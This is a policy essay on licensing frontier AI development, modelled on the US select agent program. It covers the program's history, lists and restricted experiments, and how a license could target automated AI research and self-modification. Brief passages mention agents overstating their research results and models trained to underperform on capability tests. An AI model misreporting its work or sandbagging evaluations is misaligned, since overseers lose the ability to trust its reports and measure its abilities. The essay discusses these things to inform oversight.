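# Licensing dangerous AI development on the model of select agent regulation

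## The select agent program and the proposal to copy it for AI

The United States government controls laboratory work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government has listed because they could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus, the foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin, a poison from castor beans. Anyone who wants to hold a select agent must register with the government, with a few exemptions, such as for a hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample. Registration brings background checks, security rules and inspections. Since 2023 some AI policy researchers have cited the program as a precedent for licensing the development of the most capable AI systems. They cite it because it licenses research, whereas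 most licenses concern the sale or use of a finished product.

### From a mail-order fraud to a licensing system

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had once belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. He asked about the order so insistently that the staff grew suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found three vials in the glove compartment of his car. The samples had lost much of their potency. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, prosecutors were shaken that no federal law restricted possession of the germ. A 1989 statute punished possession of a biological agent for use as a weapon, but Harris said he was researching a book. The prosecutors charged him only with fraud, for telling the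 supplier that the bacteria were for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count and got 18 months' probation.

Congress responded in a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 by directing the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From April 1997, a laboratory that wanted to send or receive a listed agent had to register. Congress said in findings attached to the act, which the U.S. Code reprints, that the government should regulate both "transfer and possession". But the rule covered only transfers, so a laboratory that stored plague bacteria without shipping or ordering any did not have to register.

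Congress began to close that gap after October 2001, when four letters containing anthrax went through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history. (The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory.) The USA PATRIOT Act, passed the same month, banned possession of select agents by "restricted persons", such as fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required every facility that possessed select agents to register, not just those that sent or received them, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The act also ordered a national database of who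 held which agents. A companion law gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over threats to animals and plants. Anyone who knowingly holds a select agent without registration now risks up to five years in prison, whether or not they lied to the supplier.

The program took its present form in February 2003, when the new rules came into effect. Laboratories had until that November to register or stop work. In 2012, following a 2010 order from President Obama, the agencies made one large change by designating the highest-risk agents as Tier 1 and requiring stricter security for them.

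Since the crime depends on the list, the statute has to cite the list correctly, and for years it did not. In 2017 prosecutors in Georgia charged William Christopher Gibbs with unregistered possession of ricin, one of the best-known poisons on the list. The statute identified select agents by citing two sections of the health department's regulations, but in 2005 the department had moved part of its list, including ricin, to a section the statute did not cite. The judge applied the statute as written and dismissed the indictment in 2018. On the court's reading, the criminal ban had not covered ricin for thirteen years. The House Judiciary Committee, in *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019), called this a "scrivener's error" and recommended a bill to correct it.

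### The program today

CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture, run the program jointly. CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and APHIS regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Both agencies regulate agents that threaten people and animals alike, such as anthrax.

The select agent program covers the agents on a list that the agencies review at least every two years. The list has 63 entries, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page. An organization that wants to work with a listed agent must apply for registration, which is the program's license and names the agents, work, places and people it covers. The organization appoints a responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment on each person who will have access, checking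 their records for anything that legally bars them. For Tier 1 agents, the employer also carries out a suitability assessment, judging whether to trust that person both initially and on a continuing basis. Laboratories must write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, keep inventories, and get permission before an agent moves from one organization to another. Even registered laboratories need specific approval before doing a few kinds of work, called restricted experiments. Inspectors visit before registration, at each three-year renewal and at least once in between, often unannounced. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the program can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for fines or notify the FBI of a possible crime.

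The Federal Select Agent Program is small. On December 31, 2024, it had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people, according to the newest annual report that CDC lists. The organizations include universities, companies, nonprofits and government laboratories. CDC is the main contact for 193 of them and APHIS for 37. The number of organizations has fallen by more than half, from 521 at the end of 2003 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023), while the number of approved people has risen from 7,636 in the program's first year or so. The average has therefore grown from roughly 15 approved people per organization to 39, so the work is now concentrated in fewer, larger organizations.

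### Why AI researchers cite it

A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and a bank needs a license before it takes deposits. Both requirements apply at the point where a product or service reaches the public. The select agent program applies much earlier, since scientists need a registration before they work with a select agent, even if they have no product in mind. In an interview for a 2023 report on the program, a former CDC official who now helps run a high-containment laboratory argued that this is because the danger comes from an ingredient of the research, whereas with cars or financial products it comes from what the research produces.

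*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) brought this precedent into the debate on AI. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They used "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so much of the regulation they proposed would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

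They considered requiring a license to deploy such a model widely and found that this might not be enough. Their first argument for also licensing development is that a thief could take the model, or an employee could leak it, during testing, before a deployment license would be required. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Development also has no clear end, because companies use models internally and give them to paid testers well before release. Some models may never be widely released, because the developer uses them to create something else and distributes that instead. Anderljung and colleagues added that licensing development would let the regulator see what was coming and adapt its rules sooner.

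A development license of this kind might require a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level) to protect its model weights from theft, record safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder regulation looks inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to the risk, and they wanted subsidies so that compliance costs would not shut out smaller firms.

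They mention the select agent program in one sentence of their argument, alongside the special certificates that the US requires for experimental aircraft. They wrote that in both cases someone holds "a potentially dangerous object". That phrase fairly describes a vial of plague or a finished set of weights, but it fits less well at the start of a training run, when the object does not exist yet and nobody can be sure how dangerous it will be. A license for AI development would have to cover that stage as well, so a regulator would have to do more than it does under the select agent program.

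### *Catching bugs* and its evidence

In December 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the fullest attempt to draw lessons from the program, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023). The paper concluded that the program had probably made the country safer and that it is a good precedent for an AI license covering research and development, so long as the license applies only to high-risk work.

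Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that federal inspectors can have enough expertise to oversee a technical field if they receive continuing training and outside scientific advice. However, they expected governments to have more trouble hiring AI experts than biologists. Their main criticism was that the select agent program mostly applies rules to hazards on a fixed list (list-based regulation) instead of assessing each case and setting the rules accordingly (risk-based regulation). The program therefore handles known pathogens well but largely misses those that a laboratory might engineer, which they regard as the source of the largest catastrophes. They preferred the Canadian system, which keeps a list but also requires laboratories to assess and plan for the risks of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

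They did not think risk assessment would be easy for AI, since a model's capabilities are hard to forecast before training. Where the evidence cannot show that a risk is acceptable, they suggested combining assessments with other measures, up to slowing or pausing development. They also criticized the program for being reactive, and its history supports this criticism, since Congress acted once after Harris and again after the anthrax letters. They took this as a warning for AI, which is developing quickly.

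The evaluation bases these conclusions on published data, earlier literature and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked as inspectors for the program. All three judged registration effective. They know the system from the inside, but three is a small number, and former inspectors are not the most likely people to call the program a mistake. The main figure offered in support is that the program suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya compared this with the roughly 300 organizations registered in 2016 and called it a reasonably high proportion. But 521 organizations were registered at the end of 2003, so the share of all those that passed through the program is below 2 percent. A bigger problem is that a count of suspensions shows that the regulator acted, but not how many accidents or thefts there would otherwise have been.

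Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledged that some of their lessons for AI are ideas AI experts already favored, illustrated by the program rather than drawn from evidence about it. This is partly true of the case for a development license. The program shows that the US government can license research and keep doing so for two decades, but whether AI needs the same treatment depends on arguments about AI, like those of Anderljung and colleagues.

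### Self-modifying AI and automated AI research

Both works discuss a license for frontier development as a whole. A narrower license would cover only two activities within it.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train or improve AI systems. Engineers normally choose the data, write and run the training code, test the resulting model and decide what to change next. An AI system can take over any of these steps. It might only draft code that an engineer reads and corrects. In the most automated case, a group of AI systems proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to build the next model, and people mostly see the outcome.

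Autonomous self-modification means an AI system changing its own weights, code or training, or those of its successor, without a person approving each change. It overlaps with automated research, but either can occur without the other. If an AI system does research and a person approves every change it proposes, that is automated research but not autonomous self-modification. A customer-service system that keeps retraining itself on its own conversations, with nobody checking the updates, is modifying itself autonomously, though few people would call that research.

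The first argument for licensing these activities separately is that all of this work can happen inside one company, on its own computers, with nothing released, so a license to deploy would never apply. The second is that an approval covers a particular model tested at a particular time, and a system that rewrites itself may no longer be that model a week later. When a person has to approve each change, there is at least a natural moment to test again. The third is that if each generation of AI helps to build the next, capabilities could grow faster than evaluators can measure them, and a flaw that nobody caught in one generation could pass into its successors. Anderljung and colleagues, writing about frontier models in general, listed avoiding large jumps in capability between generations among the stricter standards that might become necessary.

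A narrow license would also leave most AI developers alone, much as the select agent program leaves alone the many biologists who work on ordinary microbes. This is probably its biggest practical attraction, but it depends on regulators being able to tell who needs a license. For pathogens, they can usually do so by identifying the organism. Automated research is harder to classify because it comes in degrees. An engineer who lets a model write part of a training script has already automated a little of the research, and no sensible regulator would require a license for that. A narrow license would also miss some dangers. A model that people designed and trained by hand, approving every step, could still help someone make a weapon, and thieves could still steal its weights.

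## Listed agents and restricted experiments

The program has two legal triggers, the list of select agents and the rule on restricted experiments. The list accounts for most of the program's oversight, because few laboratories ask to do a restricted experiment.

### How an agent gets on the list

The U.S. Code requires the health secretary, when deciding whether to list an agent, to consider what exposure does to people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children. The law sets no threshold for any of these criteria and no formula for combining them. CDC splits them into fifteen narrower factors, listed in its latest revision of the list in the Federal Register (2024), including the share of patients who die, how long the agent survives in the air, how easy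 it is to produce and whether it can be genetically altered. Unlike the health statute, the Agriculture Department's statute, which FindLaw reprints, also requires the department to consider whether the harm done by listing an agent would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving it off.

The list still shows its origins in arms control. According to *Pathogen Security*, officials chose the 42 entries on the first list, in 1997, from an export-control list kept by the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The officials considered both how sick an agent made people and whether anyone had already made a weapon from it.

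The latest two-yearly review of the list took almost five years. CDC asked for comments in March 2020, and an advisory committee of government experts met seven times that year to go through them. The proposed rule came out in January 2024 and the final rule that December. The modest changes took effect on January 16, 2025. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the agencies removed five agents, updated some names, relaxed the limit for one toxin and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, but added nothing to the list.

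Three of the five removals were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of them. Researchers, state veterinarians and livestock groups said the listing had held back better diagnostic tests and wildlife vaccines, and that fewer people were entering the field. CDC agreed to the removal because the disease rarely kills, rarely spreads between people and responds to antibiotics. Most of this was known years before 2020, so for years the rules obstructed research on a disease that CDC now says does not belong on the list.

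CDC can list agents faster by using an interim final rule, which an agency can issue before it takes public comments. In November 2021, it used one to add certain hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 to the select agent list.

### Tier 1

The 2010 executive order that created Tier 1 reserved it for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Thirteen of the 44 entries that CDC regulates, alone or with APHIS, are now in Tier 1, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, describes the extra requirements, which include more physical barriers, intrusion detection, limits on access outside business hours and annual briefings on insider threats, in addition to the suitability assessment of staff.

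The decision on Nipah virus in the latest review shows how much judgment the process involves. Nine of the ten people who commented on the proposal opposed it, most because they saw no reason to treat Nipah differently from other viruses that need the highest containment. CDC adopted it anyway, citing the virus's fatality rate of 40 to 100 percent, its low infectious dose and its spread between people.

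The other decision concerned the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin. CDC proposed to remove them from Tier 1 but leave the toxin in. In the final rule, it kept the bacteria in Tier 1 even though it still held that they do not meet the standard. Several laboratories had pointed out that they would otherwise have to follow different rules for the bacteria and the toxin, sometimes within a single experiment, and CDC agreed that this would confuse laboratories and make compliance hard to assess.

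### What the rules exempt

The rules for toxins depend on quantity. A toxin cannot reproduce, so a small enough amount can do only limited harm, whereas a few bacteria can grow into a large culture. The federal regulation *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR) exempts a lead scientist who never holds more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2, a poison from molds. The 2024 review doubled the limit for conotoxins, which come from cone snails, to 200 milligrams. CDC based the change on Homeland Security models of attacks through air and food, in which conotoxins' lethal dose was close to that of toxins with much higher limits. Anyone who passes on an exempt amount must still record who the recipient is and why they need it, and must report suspicious activity.

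A laboratory can also ask CDC to exclude a weakened strain if it can show that the strain poses no severe threat. The exclusion ends if someone restores or enhances the strain's ability to cause disease. This is one of the few cases where an agent's legal status depends on what scientists have done to it and not just on its name.

CDC excludes a milder variant of monkeypox virus from the select agent regulations, but only for holders who can show they have that variant. Many diagnostic tests cannot tell the variants apart, and CDC treats a sample as a select agent if its variant has not been identified.

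A diagnostic laboratory cannot know in advance that a blood sample contains plague, so it does not have to register if it secures the agent, reports it and either destroys it or transfers it to a registered laboratory, in most cases within seven days. Licensed medical products are also exempt, so a clinic can keep Botox without registering. In a public health emergency, the health secretary can exempt a person or organization for 30 days and extend the exemption once.

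### Restricted experiments

The eCFR's *Restricted experiments* sets out three categories:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, or selecting for resistance, where the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the result could make disease harder to control in people, animals or crops
- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely potent select toxin, meaning one that kills half of the animals exposed to it at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight
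- creating hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus by moving genes that help cause disease from one to the other

A laboratory needs approval to do these experiments or possess their products. CDC took the idea from genetic engineering guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had written for research it funds, and made it binding on everyone in 2005. The 2021 rule added the hybrid viruses.

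*Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2023) describes how CDC approves these experiments. The laboratory submits a written request that explains the experiment and its purpose, the genetic material it will insert, the organism that will receive it and the containment. If the work involves drug resistance, the laboratory must also state whether another method would work. This matters because geneticists often add a resistance gene only as a marker. They treat the culture with an antibiotic, and only the cells that took up the new DNA survive.

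CDC then decides whether the experiment is restricted. Its reviewers ask whether doctors use the drug against that disease, in the United States or abroad, and whether other drugs would still work. A committee of government experts considers any request that raises a new issue and makes a recommendation. The director of CDC's select agent division decides, and can rely on precedent if the committee has already reviewed a similar case. CDC also looks at the laboratory's plans for security and emergencies and at the background checks on its staff. An approval comes with conditions, such as destroying the strains when the study ends. It covers only the laboratory and lead scientist who requested it, so another team that wants to do the same work must apply separately.

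Smith and colleagues counted 113 requests from 2014 to 2021. CDC found that 93 did not meet the definition of a restricted experiment. It approved 12 of the other 20 and denied 8. *Restricted experiments*, a post from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes an earlier study's figures for the preceding eight years.

| | 2006–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 618 | 113 |
| Requests per year | 77 | 14 |
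| Met the definition | 91 | 20 |
| Approved | 31 | 12 |
| Denied | 60 | 8 |
| Denied, as a share of those that met the definition | 66% | 40% |

In the later period, CDC had to rule on only two or three restricted experiments a year. The number of requests ranged from one to 54 a year, few enough for a committee to read each one closely. All 20 restricted experiments came from nine organizations, out of an average of 276 registered with CDC.

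All the denials behind the 40 percent rate involved drug resistance. CDC denied eight of the nine requests in that category and approved all eleven requests to make DNA encoding botulinum toxin. It allowed one study of monkeypox samples resistant to tecovirimat, then an experimental treatment, because few other treatments existed and testing this one was worth the risk. All 60 denials in the earlier period also concerned drug resistance. In practice, the review has worked as a near-ban on making dangerous pathogens harder to treat, combined with a safety check on toxin genes.

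The number of denials is better evidence than the number of suspended registrations that the program changes what scientists do, because each denial legally barred an experiment that somebody wanted to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya credited the program with preventing about ten experiments, and including the earlier period brings the total to 68. But nobody knows whether any of the 68 would have led to an accident or an attack, or what doctors might have learned from them.

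The fall in requests is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues think laboratories came to understand the rules better and stopped asking about experiments that did not need approval. This is plausible, but some scientists may have dropped projects they expected CDC to refuse, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The study found no violations between 2014 and 2021, but it would have missed any unapproved experiment that a laboratory concealed. Smith and colleagues work for the division that decides on the requests. The rule on hybrid coronaviruses took effect after the study period ended, so the figures do not show how CDC handles those experiments.

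### What a list of names misses

Microbes are hard to sort into distinct kinds. *Bacillus cereus* is a common soil bacterium, best known for causing food poisoning, but some strains carry genes much like those of anthrax and cause a similar disease, so the government had to list that variety separately. Taxonomists also revise their categories. The list now covers the whole genus *Ebolavirus*, and CDC confirmed that this includes any virus classified in the genus. CDC declined a commenter's request to extend the rule to any strain, natural or artificial, that is similar enough to the genus.

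The select agent program covers genetically modified versions of listed agents, along with DNA or RNA that can produce a listed virus or toxin. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law paper, it does not cover shorter genetic sequences that could contribute to a dangerous organism. It also misses unlisted pathogens that scientists make more dangerous. The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, is not a select agent. Adding the disease-causing genes of the 2003 SARS virus would make it one, but a scientist who made it more contagious in some other way would not need a registration under this program. Even for listed agents, increasing contagiousness is not among the three restricted categories. A laboratory making Ebola more contagious would need a registration that covered the work, but would not face the extra review required for adding drug resistance.

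Regulating genetic sequences instead of named agents would require a regulator to predict from a DNA sequence whether an organism is dangerous enough to list. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a National Research Council report requested by NIH, concluded that this was not feasible and would not be for the foreseeable future. A microbe's ability to infect, spread and kill depends on many genes acting together, and on the host and the environment. Scientists could not predict those traits from a sequence reliably enough to decide who needs a license and who has committed a crime. Some reasons for listing an agent, such as the lack of a vaccine, do not depend on its genome.

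The council thought a less ambitious system could work, in which a regulator would compare a new sequence with those of known select agents and their close relatives to define what counts as the listed species. This would help with blurred species boundaries, but not with a pathogen unlike any on the list. For sequences that were merely suspicious, the council described a "yellow flag" system. An order for DNA that matched a sequence of concern, such as a gene that helps a microbe cause disease, would prompt follow-up questions, but the match alone would not make the DNA a select agent. A warning can rest on much weaker evidence than a prohibition because a false alarm leads to questions rather than prosecution. However, the council's verdict on prediction is sixteen years old, and computer models of biology have improved greatly since then, so it should not be taken as a limit on what is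 possible now.

In the 2024 review, one commenter told CDC that a list no longer fits the threat and that the program should move to tiers based on risk. CDC replied that the statute requires it to keep a list, but said it might consider more tiers next time. Another commenter asked why the list omits H2N2, the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic, even though government scientists had warned that it could cause another. CDC made no change and gave no reason specific to H2N2, though it may have good ones.

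### Canada's broader license

Canada requires a license for work with human pathogens of every risk group except the lowest, so even work with common organisms such as *Salmonella* needs one. It has stricter rules for a list of especially dangerous agents, but it also regulates pathogens that aren't on the list. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), Canada and Great Britain both regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens and built their systems in response to laboratory accidents. The American program grew out of fear of terrorism, which probably explains some of the difference, since many pathogens that could infect a technician would make poor weapons.

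To get a Canadian license for research, an organization must assess the risks of its work and submit a plan for controlling them. The plan has to cover research that someone could misuse, from the design of a project to the publication of its results. The system therefore covers a project to engineer a new pathogen before the pathogen exists.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred this system, but even they called it likely far from perfect. A requirement to plan for misuse works only if the laboratory recognizes that its research could be misused, and they acknowledge that informed experts disagree about the danger of pathogens that nobody has made yet. A list at least gives everyone the same answer, which is a reason to keep one alongside the plans, as Canada does.

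### US policy on enhanced pathogens

The United States has tried to cover engineered pathogens through conditions on research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or kill more often. He also ordered a new policy, which the White House released in July 2026.

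The policy drops the list of agents and seems to cover every pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Scientists and universities must identify any research that could produce a seriously harmful agent, and weigh its risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent board takes over the review from the funding agencies. The government will not fund seven kinds of research, so these are not reviewed. They include making a pathogen more contagious or better at evading the immune system, and reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, which NIH scientists had worked on in 2012. The funding ban also covers "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

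Scientists disagree about the policy, and some of its critics wanted tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remained paused under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that officials had also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to pathogens. A rule based on risk can therefore restrict harmless work too, and scientists have a harder time predicting when it will. The policy gave agencies 120 days to publish detailed guidance, a deadline that fell in late November 2026.

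NIH is also rewriting the genetic engineering guidelines from which CDC took its restricted experiments. NIH's August *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the guidelines to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed on October 19.

The new policy works through federal funding, which leaves a large gap. The select agent program is the only federal oversight of laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), and it covers only listed agents. A company that used its own money to make an unlisted pathogen more contagious could therefore fall outside both systems. The administration also wants to regulate privately funded work, but it needs Congress to pass a law to do so. A similar policy for AI would have the same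 gap, because private companies fund most frontier development and conditions on research grants would hardly affect them.

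## Which AI activities would need a license

A scientist can check whether a microbe is on the select agent list. A law on automated AI research or autonomous self-modification would instead have to describe an activity, precisely enough for an engineer to know before starting a job whether it needs a license. The failed ricin prosecution in Georgia shows how literally a court may read the definition of such an offense.

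*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing requirements for frontier AI. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as regulators gain expertise. That advice suits the duties attached to a license better than the test for who needs one. A company can discuss with its regulator what counts as adequate security, but it has to know before it starts an activity whether it needs a license.

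### AI already does much of the work

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was completing 91.3 percent of code changes inside Google DeepMind by September 2026, and puts the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI at 80 to 90 percent. But only 11.9 percent of Google DeepMind's merge requests, the bundles of changes that go into the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. The rest still needed a person to set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds or rewrite central parts by hand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was taking over some components while people stayed involved.

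"Fully autonomous" here meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction. That definition is reasonable for a statistic but would be easy to evade as a legal test, since an engineer could make an autonomous change count as supervised by typing "go on" as a third instruction.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes the practice as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next systems, so his claim does not necessarily contradict the October finding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor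 fully autonomously, and says Anthropic has not reached that point. If Congress required a license for "recursive self-improvement", the requirement would cover every leading lab today under the broader meaning and possibly none under the narrower one.

Anthropic also describes how its own work changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code, then they began copying snippets from chatbots, and later agents edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It is hard to find a point in that history when a regulator could have said automated research began.

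### The companies' own thresholds

Each of the three companies has published a threshold for this capability in a voluntary safety policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, considers the threshold crossed if Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

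Progress doubles when one year brings as much of it as two normal years would. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Doubled progress would then mean a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year, far more than 18-fold.

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the threshold is now replacing its whole research staff or doubling the rate of progress. There may be good reasons for the change, but a licensing law could not leave such a decision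 to the licensee. Anthropic concedes in the current policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two levels for models that contribute to AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and this has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Google recommends stronger protection of the weights at each level. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but only for release outside the company and for high-risk internal use, "not further development". Running the model as an autonomous researcher might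 count as high-risk internal use. Without such use, Google could keep developing the model without a safety case as long as it judged the weights secure enough. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to regulating development. The April 2025 version sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several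 months. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist" or explains which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5. The evaluators for biological and cyber risks included the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

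Most of these tests would come too late to trigger a license requirement. A regulator has to grant a license before the work starts, and several months of accelerated progress show that the work has already succeeded. Tests of what a model could do, such as replace a research team, can be applied earlier, but they require reliable measurements of that ability.

### How researchers measure automated research

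METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Cost is probably part of the difficulty, because testing whether a model can do a job that takes weeks requires finding such jobs and usually paying experts to do them for comparison.

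Models do much worse when they have to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of its performance gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results on a single technique, and agents might do better on others. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning to regulators who would rely on an agent's account of its own research.

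The companies also hold data that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use agents, what this costs relative to human labor, how researchers spend their time, how many lines of code change and how many experiments they run. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Such figures are easy to collect but are a poor measure of how fast the science is moving, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Google uses information about its own research speed to assess its thresholds, reasonably assuming that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. A regulator would therefore need access to internal records as well as the finished model.

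### Four possible triggers

Training compute is the simplest trigger. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from an advocacy group, would require a license to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers can estimate this figure before they start, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

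Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of text it learns from, takes about 10^25 operations. ControlAI would also license data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A center at exactly that speed would need 10^8 seconds, just over three years, to reach the training threshold, so any center that could reach it in a few months would need a license too.

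A compute trigger covers large training runs, including those in which people approve every step, but misses most self-modification. Suppose the same 100-billion-weight model retrains itself each night on a billion tokens of its own conversations. Each update takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, so the model could continue for 45 years before the total reached 10^25. A developer could also avoid the threshold by splitting a project into separate runs, starting from a model that another company has trained, or finding more efficient methods. The law could prevent the first two by counting all the compute that went into a model, whoever paid for it.

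A capability trigger would instead apply to AI systems that scored above some level on tests of research skill. It would cover strong systems, however little they cost to train, and exempt weak ones. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a model's score may understate what it can do as part of a larger system. Google expects acceleration to come more from several models working together within a company's processes than from any single model. A developer could also test halfheartedly, or train a model to do badly on the tests. Anderson-Samways and Acharya discussed a similar problem with inspection checklists, since an organization that knows what inspectors will check can hide its faults. They found the evidence on this ambiguous, and suggested keeping the checklist secret and changing it often.

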